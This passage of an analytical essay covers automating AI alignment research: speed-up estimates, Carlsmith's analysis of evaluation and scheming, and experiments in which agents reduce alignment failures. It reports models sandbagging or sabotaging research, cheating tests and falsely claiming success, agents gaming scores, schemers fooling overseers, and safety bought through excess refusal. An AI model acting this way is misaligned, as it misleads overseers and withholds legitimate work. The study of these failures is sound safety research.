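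The 10% is invented, and the real share would vary from project to project. It might be tiny for an experiment that produces a clear number and most of the work for a conceptual argument. AI can reduce the share by explaining results better or finding mistakes before a person looks, while harder research could increase it. A company can also reduce it by checking less, but then its research will seem to go faster while more mistakes get through.

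Anthropic says its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the news site The Decoder reports that the real productivity gain is unclear and that human review of the code has become a bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that a large rise in code output need not speed up research by the same amount. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half of their work cannot go any faster, even instant code would only double the pace of their research. Kwa presents his modelling and conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with them.

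### Which work AI can take over first

A single speed-up estimate for all safety research hides large differences between kinds of work. Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes pipeline automation, in which people design a process and AI runs it, from research automation, in which AI takes over the research itself, including coming up with ideas. For example, people might decide what a test of dishonesty should measure and have AI write thousands of questions for it, which would be pipeline automation. If AI decided that dishonesty was the wrong thing to test and came up with something better, that would be research automation.

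Hobbhahn wrote in 2025 that AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that it could do research by itself. He thought pipelines would work well for writing tests and searching for failures, and for interpretability once people had answered the conceptual question behind a method. He expected them to help less with studies of why models behave as they do, because the purpose of those studies is to produce insights.

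He wants researchers to build the pipelines early, so they can plug in each new model on the day it arrives. He also suggests that they write detailed research proposals and find reliable measures of progress now, because people who direct many automated researchers will spend most of their time choosing projects and judging results. This preparation would reduce the human share in the checking formula before AI gets more capable. Hobbhahn also asks which safety methods could turn a billion dollars of computing power into predictable improvements. With more of these methods, safety research could make better use of the computers that a paused company no longer needs for training.

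One forecast estimates the order in which research areas will reach a tenfold speed-up in overall progress, meaning that a field does in one year what would take ten with current tools. It scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores where AI could speed up the work more easily. The quality of feedback and the dependence on labour rather than computing power have the largest weights, at 2.5 each, followed by the need for new insight at 1.5 and the length of tasks at 1. Companies' incentives to automate, the risk of sabotage by scheming systems, and the available training data have smaller weights.

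| Research area | Kind | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
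| Better algorithms for pre-training | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to judge) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Better algorithms for pre-training, the long first stage of training, are the only capabilities area that scores below any safety area. They score low because testing them takes so much computing power. Under this forecast, most capabilities research would therefore reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does.

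The scores also show the two effects behind Greenblatt's estimate. Capabilities areas average 7.5 on feedback, compared with 3.4 for safety areas. Safety areas average 8.1 on dependence on labour, compared with 4.5 for capabilities areas. Leaving out feedback makes the two groups almost equal, while leaving out dependence on labour puts capabilities research much further ahead. Alignment theory has the highest possible score for dependence on labour but still ranks last, because progress in it is very hard to verify and comes mainly from new insight.

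These scores are rough opinions, and the weights are uncertain too. The author spent about a week on the forecast and combined personal ratings with ratings from three AI models. The author reports that the overall conclusion holds without the factor for scheming.

A commenter objected that the forecast underrates a future problem for capabilities research. Researchers who want to improve an AI that already handles week-long tasks have to test it on tasks of that length, or find a quicker test that predicts the result. Many alignment experiments would still work with tasks that take minutes or hours. If this is right, capabilities research could slow down as systems improve, and safety research might lag behind it by less than the 0.6 figure implies.

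Companies can also change the order by choosing what to use a new model for first. The forecast suggests that a company could apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. This would give safety research a head start even if AI were worse at it than at capabilities research, but the company would use up a month of its lead with every model.

### How far AI has already speeded up research

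Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. The evidence has to come from inside AI companies, which have published several measures of different things.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI R&D its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic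 measured.

Anthropic reports these figures about itself, based on internal records such as Slack messages. The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't directly give a speed-up. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else went at the old pace, AI R&D would go only 1.35 times faster. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because the work it leads still takes time and supervision.

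OpenAI instead reports a milestone. In an early September post about its progress in automating research, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ghaffary also mentions the post in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This too is OpenAI's own assessment, and it indicates how difficult a task its agents can handle, but not how much they speed up its research.

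METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has tried to estimate the speed-up using interviews with Anthropic's researchers and the company's internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. These figures describe overall progress in capabilities, which also depends on computing power.

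The estimated AI R&D speed-up has grown quickly. According to thezvi, the documentation for Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier. A later document put it at about 1.7, or about 1.9 when unreleased models are counted. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. His low forecast is a reason to treat his other numbers in this area cautiously, though it doesn't show that the 0.6 exponent is wrong, since the exponent describes how two speed-ups are related.

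Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company said in its share-listing document it might soon meet. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capabilities must be advancing, or be expected to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

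Outsiders cannot fully check METR's result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He said the redactions were meant to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster, and promised an analysis by Anthropic (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Even so, METR's estimate is better evidence than the staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. In a May review of that report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing,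 and because earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Greenblatt's formula takes labour as its input, so before using METR's 2, one would have to work out how much extra labour produced the extra progress. If AI alone made capabilities progress 1.7 times faster, and progress grew as the square root of labour, AI would have multiplied labour by about 2.9. That would put Anthropic close to initial transformative AI, and safety research would be going about 1.9 times faster. Both assumptions are invented for illustration, and other reasonable ones would give quite different answers.

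None of these measures gives a speed-up for safety research. The closest is Anthropic's breakdown of its computing power for one week in July. According to Mint, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. This fits Greenblatt's view that safety research depends relatively more on labour, which agents can supply, though a single week is weak evidence. Because safety's overall share is so small, a company could also greatly expand safety research during a pause by moving computing power and agents from capabilities research. This would add to any gain from better AI, but the benefit would depend on the quality of the agents' work.

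## Carlsmith's analysis: why AI research on alignment can fail and how to get better work

A company gains little from giving its safety agents more computing power if their research is wrong and nobody notices. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith examines this danger and other ways AI labour might fail to solve alignment. The essay is in the same series as his account of the sweet spot and takes up the doubts he raised there.

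Carlsmith aims for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he adapts from Jan Leike. It means AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This is less than a handoff, because people can still supervise the systems and check their work. A company could therefore have an alignment MVP while its systems were still below Max-C.

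Carlsmith thinks this is a better first goal than having people work out how to align superintelligence on their own. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, and a weaker system that also counts should be no harder to make safe. So if people can do the whole job, they can also build an alignment MVP, which would then help with the rest. He grants that building a helper is not always efficient, for example when the task is folding laundry. It makes sense if the task is hard, the helper would do a lot of it, and building the helper is much easier than doing the task. People could dispute the last condition. If making an expert-level researcher safe already involves most of the difficulty of aligning superintelligence, building one first gains little. Carlsmith doubts that it does, because he expects superintelligence to bring many new problems.

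### Ways to fail

Carlsmith first asks whether people ever get an alignment MVP. He gives these reasons why they might not:

- The systems are not capable enough.
- The systems are capable but scheming, and they sabotage the research or sandbag.
- The systems are not scheming, but people cannot evaluate their work well enough to get good research out of them.
- There is too little data. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.
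- Nobody puts in the tedious effort that automating a particular task takes, such as building the right tools and fixing problems in training.

People could also get an alignment MVP and still fail, because they might run out of time or not give the work enough computing power, staff, money or attention from leaders. In the most pessimistic case, no amount of expert-level research would be enough. Even then, Carlsmith thinks automated research could help by producing evidence of the danger, which might persuade people to stop.

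Carlsmith expects a lack of capability to be a temporary problem. A system that could cause a loss of control could probably also do expert-level alignment research, since a rogue system would eventually have to solve alignment for itself. He concludes that somebody will probably have a capable enough system for at least some time before people lose control. This is some evidence that the useful range exists, but little evidence of how wide it is. The ability to do the research might arrive only weeks before the ability to escape. A rogue system might also solve alignment long after it escaped, using abilities it lacked when it escaped.

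Carlsmith takes the shortages of time, data and effort very seriously, but his answer is simply that people have to do the work and make the time. He spends most of the essay on evaluation, which he thinks may be a more fundamental barrier. He gives three examples of how evaluation can fail without any scheming: a system can play to its reviewers' biases, cheat directly (for instance by getting around the tests for a piece of code), or produce something that leaves people with no idea what to think.

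### Checking the work and checking its source

People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or by examining whatever produced it. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also assuming that the suspect could not invent such a good story. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi from one would be much weaker evidence.

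Researchers similarly assume that their colleagues are trying to do good work, usually with good reason, so they only have to look for honest mistakes. They have less reason to assume this about an AI system, so a review process that works well for human papers may be too weak for identical papers by AI.

AI can help people check the work through scalable oversight. For example, an AI can split a hard question into easier ones, or two AIs can argue opposite sides while a person judges. Carlsmith doubts that such methods work for every task. A crowd of untrained online workers probably could not evaluate new string theory research, however many debates they heard. But an alignment MVP only has to match top experts, so the reviewers would be judging work closer to a peer's than to a superintelligence's.

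People can check the source by studying how a system's behaviour carries over from work they can judge to work they cannot. They might train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems too hard for them to mark. Interpretability could add evidence about what the system is trying to do.

### Three kinds of feedback

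Carlsmith sorts research by how people find out whether it is any good.

Progress on some work can be measured with a number. In alignment, one example is how often a coding model cheats. Researchers give the old and new versions the same thousand tasks and check whether the new one cheats less. They still have to make sure their count catches most of the cheating, but agents can use it to test many ideas without waiting for anyone's opinion.

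Carlsmith calls the next kind "normal science", in which researchers have to interpret results but can test their interpretations. For example, Betley and colleagues found that models became notably misaligned after training on insecure code. One possible explanation is that the training taught the models to see themselves as assistants that harm their users. If so, the same code should cause less misalignment when the training examples give a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a security lesson. Researchers can run that experiment, and other teams can repeat it. Reviewers may disagree about how interesting the result is, but the data limit what they can reasonably believe.

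People judging conceptual research can't settle the matter with experiments or formal proofs. Suppose an AI agent argues that a training method will keep working on systems far more capable than any that exist. Experts can look for hidden assumptions, write objections and ask the agent to reply, but in the end they have to decide whether the argument convinces them. If they are wrong, they may find out only after they have built such a system. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging this kind of work.

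Whether Carlsmith counts research as conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on how much imagination it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research, because it made predictions that people could test. Research can also become easier to check over time. Deceptive behaviour by AI was once mostly a subject for theory, but researchers can now study some versions of it in real models.

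Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research. Experiments on models run at computer speed and need relatively little computing power, unless researchers have to repeat large training runs. Researchers can also inspect and change almost anything inside a model. Companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI work in fields such as biology, and what they learn might transfer to alignment research. But they might learn it too late, or only with much more dangerous systems.

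A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thinks alignment research may always be harder to automate than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers can eventually check their progress against objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from a failure and try again. If the commenter is right, more effort would make alignment research easier to automate, but never as easy as capabilities research.

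### Automating the empirical work first

Carlsmith's main proposal is to start with the research that people can check and use it to improve their checking. His argument has four steps:

1. People can evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as other sciences, so they can automate it first.
2. Automated researchers can then run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself. They can find out which kinds of AI-assisted review catch mistakes, how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, and how to detect scheming.
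3. With better evaluation, people can judge conceptual research more reliably, or at least know when to trust the system that produced it.
4. People can therefore automate conceptual research more safely.

One such experiment would keep recent results in string theory out of a system's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce the results with the system's help, using different methods of review. A method that led them to the right answers would be a good candidate for use in research that nobody can check directly. In philosophy, researchers could plant subtle errors in arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether those readers catch the errors with AI help.

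Automating conceptual alignment research would be circular if people first had to do a lot of new conceptual research to build the automated researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't, since building a system that does physics doesn't necessarily require doing much physics.

The argument is weakest where it treats empirical work as easy to check. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that tasks that seem clear-cut involve many judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the model's response. It might also make mistakes that no person would, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.

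Another problem is that people have to combine many results into one judgement about whether the next system is safe. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that it is scheming and run ten tests. A system that isn't scheming always passes, while a schemer passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that lets a schemer pass every time. Then the chance of scheming after ten passes is still about 9%. More tests of the same kind would barely reduce that figure, however carefully the agents ran them. People also have to estimate the 10% by judgement.

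Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, but hopes people can do most of that part themselves. Carlsmith also asks how much untestable conceptual research people needed to build rockets or nuclear reactors. Engineers got most of their understanding from theories they could test, but they could also learn from failures that did not end the enterprise. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks this safe way of correcting mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

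Carlsmith's order of work still makes sense, since better tests for scheming and better review would help with control and empirical research even if conceptual research never became safe to automate. His argument is less reassuring about conceptual research, because a method that works where people know the answer may fail where they don't, and experiments on questions with known answers cannot rule this out.

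### The roadmap's tests

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap proposes ways to measure and improve a system's conceptual research before anyone relies on it. A developer would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Withhold some known results from the system and see whether it can rediscover them. The developer could train it on a limited set of texts or make it forget particular knowledge afterwards. For instance, the system might get only what people knew in 2005 and propose ideas about AI strategy, which experts would judge with hindsight.
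2. Give the system problems from unpublished research and compare its answers with what the researchers found. The roadmap suggests using theoretical work from groups such as the Alignment Research Center.
3. Set tasks that the system cannot check while it works but that people can check later. The roadmap's example is to design a rocket without any test flights, which people would then build and launch. In safety research, a system could predict how a new training method will change a model's behaviour before anyone tries it.
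4. Train the system on some kinds of test and keep other kinds out of training. If it improves only on the kinds it trained on, it has probably learned little about research in general.

Greenblatt and Larsen hope that some reasoning skills apply across many fields, so that training in conceptual physics would also help with alignment. The tests would be expensive because a system that knows nothing from after 2005 needs its own training run. Unpublished results work as tests only until their answers get into training data.

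### From a task to a score

In an invented example, a safety group has twenty finished projects that it has never published. In one, the group tested whether a detector it had built to recognise dishonest answers from a small model, which it did successfully, would also work on a larger one. It didn't, because the detector had learned to recognise hesitant wording instead of dishonesty.

The group gives an AI system its notes from before the final experiment. The system has to predict the result, explain it and design an experiment to test the explanation. Researchers who know the outcome award up to 4 points for the prediction, 4 for the explanation and 2 for the experiment. The system correctly predicts that the detector will fail and gets 4. Its explanation, that larger models represent honesty differently, is plausible but wrong and gets 1. Its proposed experiment would have exposed this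 mistake, so it gets 2, for a total of 7 out of 10.

The group repeats this with the other nineteen projects and also tests human researchers who have not seen the results. Fifteen of the twenty projects failed, and for comparison the group calculates the score for predicting failure every time and writing nothing else.

| Average points | System | Human researchers | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
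| Prediction (out of 4) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Explanation (out of 4) | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Experiment (out of 2) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total (out of 10) | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The system has a higher total score than the human researchers, but almost half of its points come from predictions, and it could have got most of those points by always being pessimistic. It is worse than the human researchers at explaining why something happened, which matters most if people want to know whether a safety method will work on the next model.

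The score could mislead in other ways. Someone may have described a result in a talk that ended up in the system's training data. The group may have misunderstood one of its own projects and would then mark a correct answer as wrong. All twenty projects also reached a clear answer, which no one has yet managed for much of the conceptual work that people want help with.

### Why a high score may not carry over

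Suppose the developer now trains the system on projects about interpretability and tests it on projects about AI strategy. If the average score rises from 5 to 8 in interpretability and from 5 to 7 in strategy, the system has probably learned something general. If the strategy score stays at 5, the system has probably learned only how to do well on interpretability projects. But both sets consist of problems with known answers, so even a rise in both scores is only indirect evidence of how well the system would do on problems whose answers aren't known.

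Bowkis and colleagues compare two similar-looking tasks, predicting the results of existing honesty tests and designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, a system could become excellent at predicting their results and remain bad at designing such experiments. People could find this out only by judging the experiments it designed, which they already found difficult. They also think AI's skill at writing is weak evidence that it can do well on tasks that are hard to judge, because people can tell fairly reliably whether they like a piece of writing.

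Training on flawed tests can increase the number of mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong arguments and reviewers catch 90 of them. Training then penalises those 90 and rewards the other 10, which pushes the system towards the kinds of mistakes reviewers miss. After more training it might make only 40 mistakes, of which reviewers catch 20. The system would be more accurate than before, but 20 mistakes would get past review instead of 10.

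Carlsmith cites work by Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model during training for bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating but did not remove it. Newer models still try to look successful when they have failed. According to developers' figures collected by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but the same habits would be harder to spot in a long argument about alignment.

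### Getting work out of a system that withholds it

A scheming system might also sabotage alignment research while doing honest work on capabilities, so people could infer little about its alignment work from progress in other fields. Reviewers would have to look for well-hidden sabotage as well as ordinary mistakes. Even if they could recognise good research, a sandbagging system would not produce it.

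Carlsmith sees three ways to get alignment research from AI despite the risk of scheming. The first capable systems might not be schemers, people might manage to detect and prevent scheming, or they might get useful work even from schemers. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he hoped that early automated researchers would resemble them. He calls using known schemers very dangerous and says people should first look for another plan. If they use schemers at all, he thinks they should do so only temporarily and should prefer empirical work, where they can check the results.

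Training may recover ability that a model withholds. Researchers have tested this on models they trained to give poor answers unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality demonstrations were usually enough to bring back the hidden ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers, also worked except on models that started out extremely weak, probably because they produced almost no good answers to reward.

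People will not always have good demonstrations or be able to tell which answers are better. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studies this problem using supervisors that cannot fully verify the work. The researchers trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then reliably recovered the models' performance by combining training on demonstrations with reinforcement learning, despite the weak supervision.

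This is encouraging for short tasks but much less so for research. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the tasks had only one step, whereas an agent on a long project would have many more chances to do subtle damage. The models had also learned to sandbag through narrow training, and a model that learned to deceive by itself might be harder to fix. The method works only as long as the model cannot tell training from real use. The tests also did not distinguish sabotage from honest failure, so a low score after training could mean either that the model was still holding back or that it had reached its limit.

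People can also misuse knowledge about sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) presents an explanation of how sandbagging works inside models trained to do it. Auditors could use this explanation to bring out hidden abilities, but the paper's ethical statement warns that others could use it to train models to sandbag in ways that resist auditing.

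### Who checks the AI overseers

Most of these methods need more checking than people can do, so frontier developers already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, including in safety evaluations. But people who cannot verify the research may also be unable to verify the overseer, and if they use another AI to check the overseer, they have to trust that AI too.

The best available reply is to test the overseers on cases where people know the answer. Carlsmith's planted errors would do this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. If an overseer finds 90 out of 100 planted errors, people know roughly how well it finds errors of that kind, but not how well it finds errors that nobody thought to plant. An overseer that comes from the same model as the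 research agent may also share its blind spots. A scheming overseer could perform well whenever it recognised a test.

People can reduce these problems by using overseers from different models and by having experts recheck some of the work the overseers approve. Breaking a question into smaller ones also helps if people can judge the smaller ones better. But some of those will still require difficult judgement, such as deciding how well results from a small model apply to a large one. AI oversight is therefore most useful for finding mistakes that people can then confirm. An overseer's approval of a conceptual argument that nobody can confirm is much weaker evidence.

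### The cost of better conceptual reasoning

The roadmap acknowledges that training systems to reason better about conceptual problems also makes them more capable in general. Even so, Greenblatt and Larsen argue that systems will need this skill before any handoff. Others go further and want developers to start training for it early.

Carlsmith also responds more broadly to the worry that safety work speeds up AI progress. He argues that much of this work only makes better use of abilities that systems already have. Companies spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers probably add little to that progress, and the safety benefits can easily outweigh what they add.

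This is a good defence of a small safety team that uses existing models to write tests. It works less well for a leading company that trains its best model in conceptual reasoning, because the company's contribution to capabilities would not be small and competitors might copy the method. Such a company has a better case if it keeps the method secret and limits the model's general capability while training it in conceptual reasoning.

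Carlsmith considers a related worry, that alignment research requires systems to think about dangerous subjects such as human psychology and computer security. He agrees that this is a reason to give them narrower scientific work instead. But frontier models have already learned about these subjects from the internet, and developers would have to change their training substantially to prevent this. He therefore thinks the extra risk from using them for alignment research is worth taking.

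## Two experiments: AI agents on alignment failures and on unpublished research questions

Carlsmith advises automating research that people can check before research that they can't. Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest how much this matters, because they got different results while relying mainly on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues gave agents alignment problems that come with a score, and the agents improved the score on every problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers rejected what the agents wrote.

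### Ten failures with a score

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that researchers already know how to measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
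| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
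| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

They used open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each failure they picked a model that did badly enough to leave room for improvement. Four agents first surveyed the published research on the failure, and then five researcher agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

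1. It read the survey and the other agents' results.
2. It chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. It received a score and posted it for the other agents.

The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. They were allowed to train the small model on public datasets, templates and its own answers, but not to train it to imitate Claude or any other stronger model. Without this rule, an agent could have written good answers for the small model to copy. That method would be little help with a developer's most capable model, which has no stronger model to copy.

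The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

If a model answers 40% of a benchmark's questions honestly and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. With shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.57, but the geometric mean is 0.4. The score is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent could not do well by ignoring a hard one.

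The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 per failure, plus the cost of the GPUs.

### How the deception method worked

Chen and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to study deception. When asked directly for the capital of Australia, the model would correctly answer Canberra, but it might answer Sydney if a document in the prompt gave Sydney as the capital.

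The agents' best method trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in one planted statement, which was true in one example and false in the other. The model learned to continue normally from the true statement and to correct the false one before giving its own answer. Its response therefore had to depend on whether the statement was true, and it could not just learn to contradict whatever appeared in the prompt. Other examples taught it to keep following harmless instructions, such as a request for a particular format. The method used roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples in total and closed 82% of the gap.

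### Overfitting and cheating

Chen and colleagues hid one additional benchmark for each failure from the agents. The model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the team applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The team also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and tests a model over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

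The improvement in Petri could be much smaller than the benchmarks suggest. Petri rates the worst behaviour in a conversation on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The winning deception method lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, lowering it to 5.4. On prompt injection, however, the winning method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. Chen and colleagues made this comparison across the leaderboard for only these two failures, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

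The agents needed several benchmarks to find methods that worked more widely. One team that tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it, but its method made the model worse on a second benchmark and barely better on a third. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. People therefore had to choose a good set of tests before the agents started.

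The check on general ability was fairly loose. It covered knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and it disqualified a method only for a statistically clear drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any single drop could be noise, but ten out of ten is hard to explain by chance. A company might well refuse to use a safety method that reduced instruction-following this much.

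AI monitors looked for cheating before and after each method ran. They found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it addressed, and none won.

Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also confirmed each case of cheating. If it fails to recognise some of its own cheating, the true rate is higher than 2.4%. Chen and colleagues add that their agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that a researcher agent that optimised harder for its score might tamper with the evaluation itself.

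### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and their ideas covered seven of the ten. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. The team then implemented and scored the ideas in the same way as the agents' methods.

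On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. They took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it, which cost about $130 in model use for a team of five, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers could not revise their ideas. They submitted a plan without seeing how it performed, so they could not fix a badly chosen setting that made an idea fail. The agents scored about 150 methods per failure and learned from the results. Choosing the best of 150 scores also favours the agents. If random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high.

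The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers' methods averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Both methods trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, so at least one researcher had thought of much the same approach without running an experiment.

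Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either, as thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty that did not. But all the runs began with a survey of human research, so this does not show that agents can do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used a single published technique. The study is good evidence that agents can adapt known methods to a measurable problem, but much weaker evidence that they can find a new approach when the known ones fail.

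### Earlier experiments and larger models

Anthropic had already run similar experiments. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents one open problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic announced this work in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

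The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement over the weak supervisor that the strong model achieved. Anthropic's researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 23%, according to Claw Times. Nine agents running on the older Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days for $18,000 and tried to game the evaluation in four ways, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026).

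Chen and colleagues extended this approach from one problem to ten, used a newer model, and compared the agents with new human ideas instead of tuned versions of old ones. They also became more careful in describing the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner titled the first version of the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a method worked. The later version removes "reliably" from the title. It also removes the quoted phrase, which is sensible because fallible people chose the benchmarks.

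In another part of the study, agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in two larger open models. The easiest way to make a model look safer was to have it refuse more requests. On the smaller model, which has 32 billion parameters, one submission scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the eventual winner, but the team disqualified it for exceeding a preset limit on refusing harmless requests. If nobody had thought of that limit beforehand, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a high safety score.

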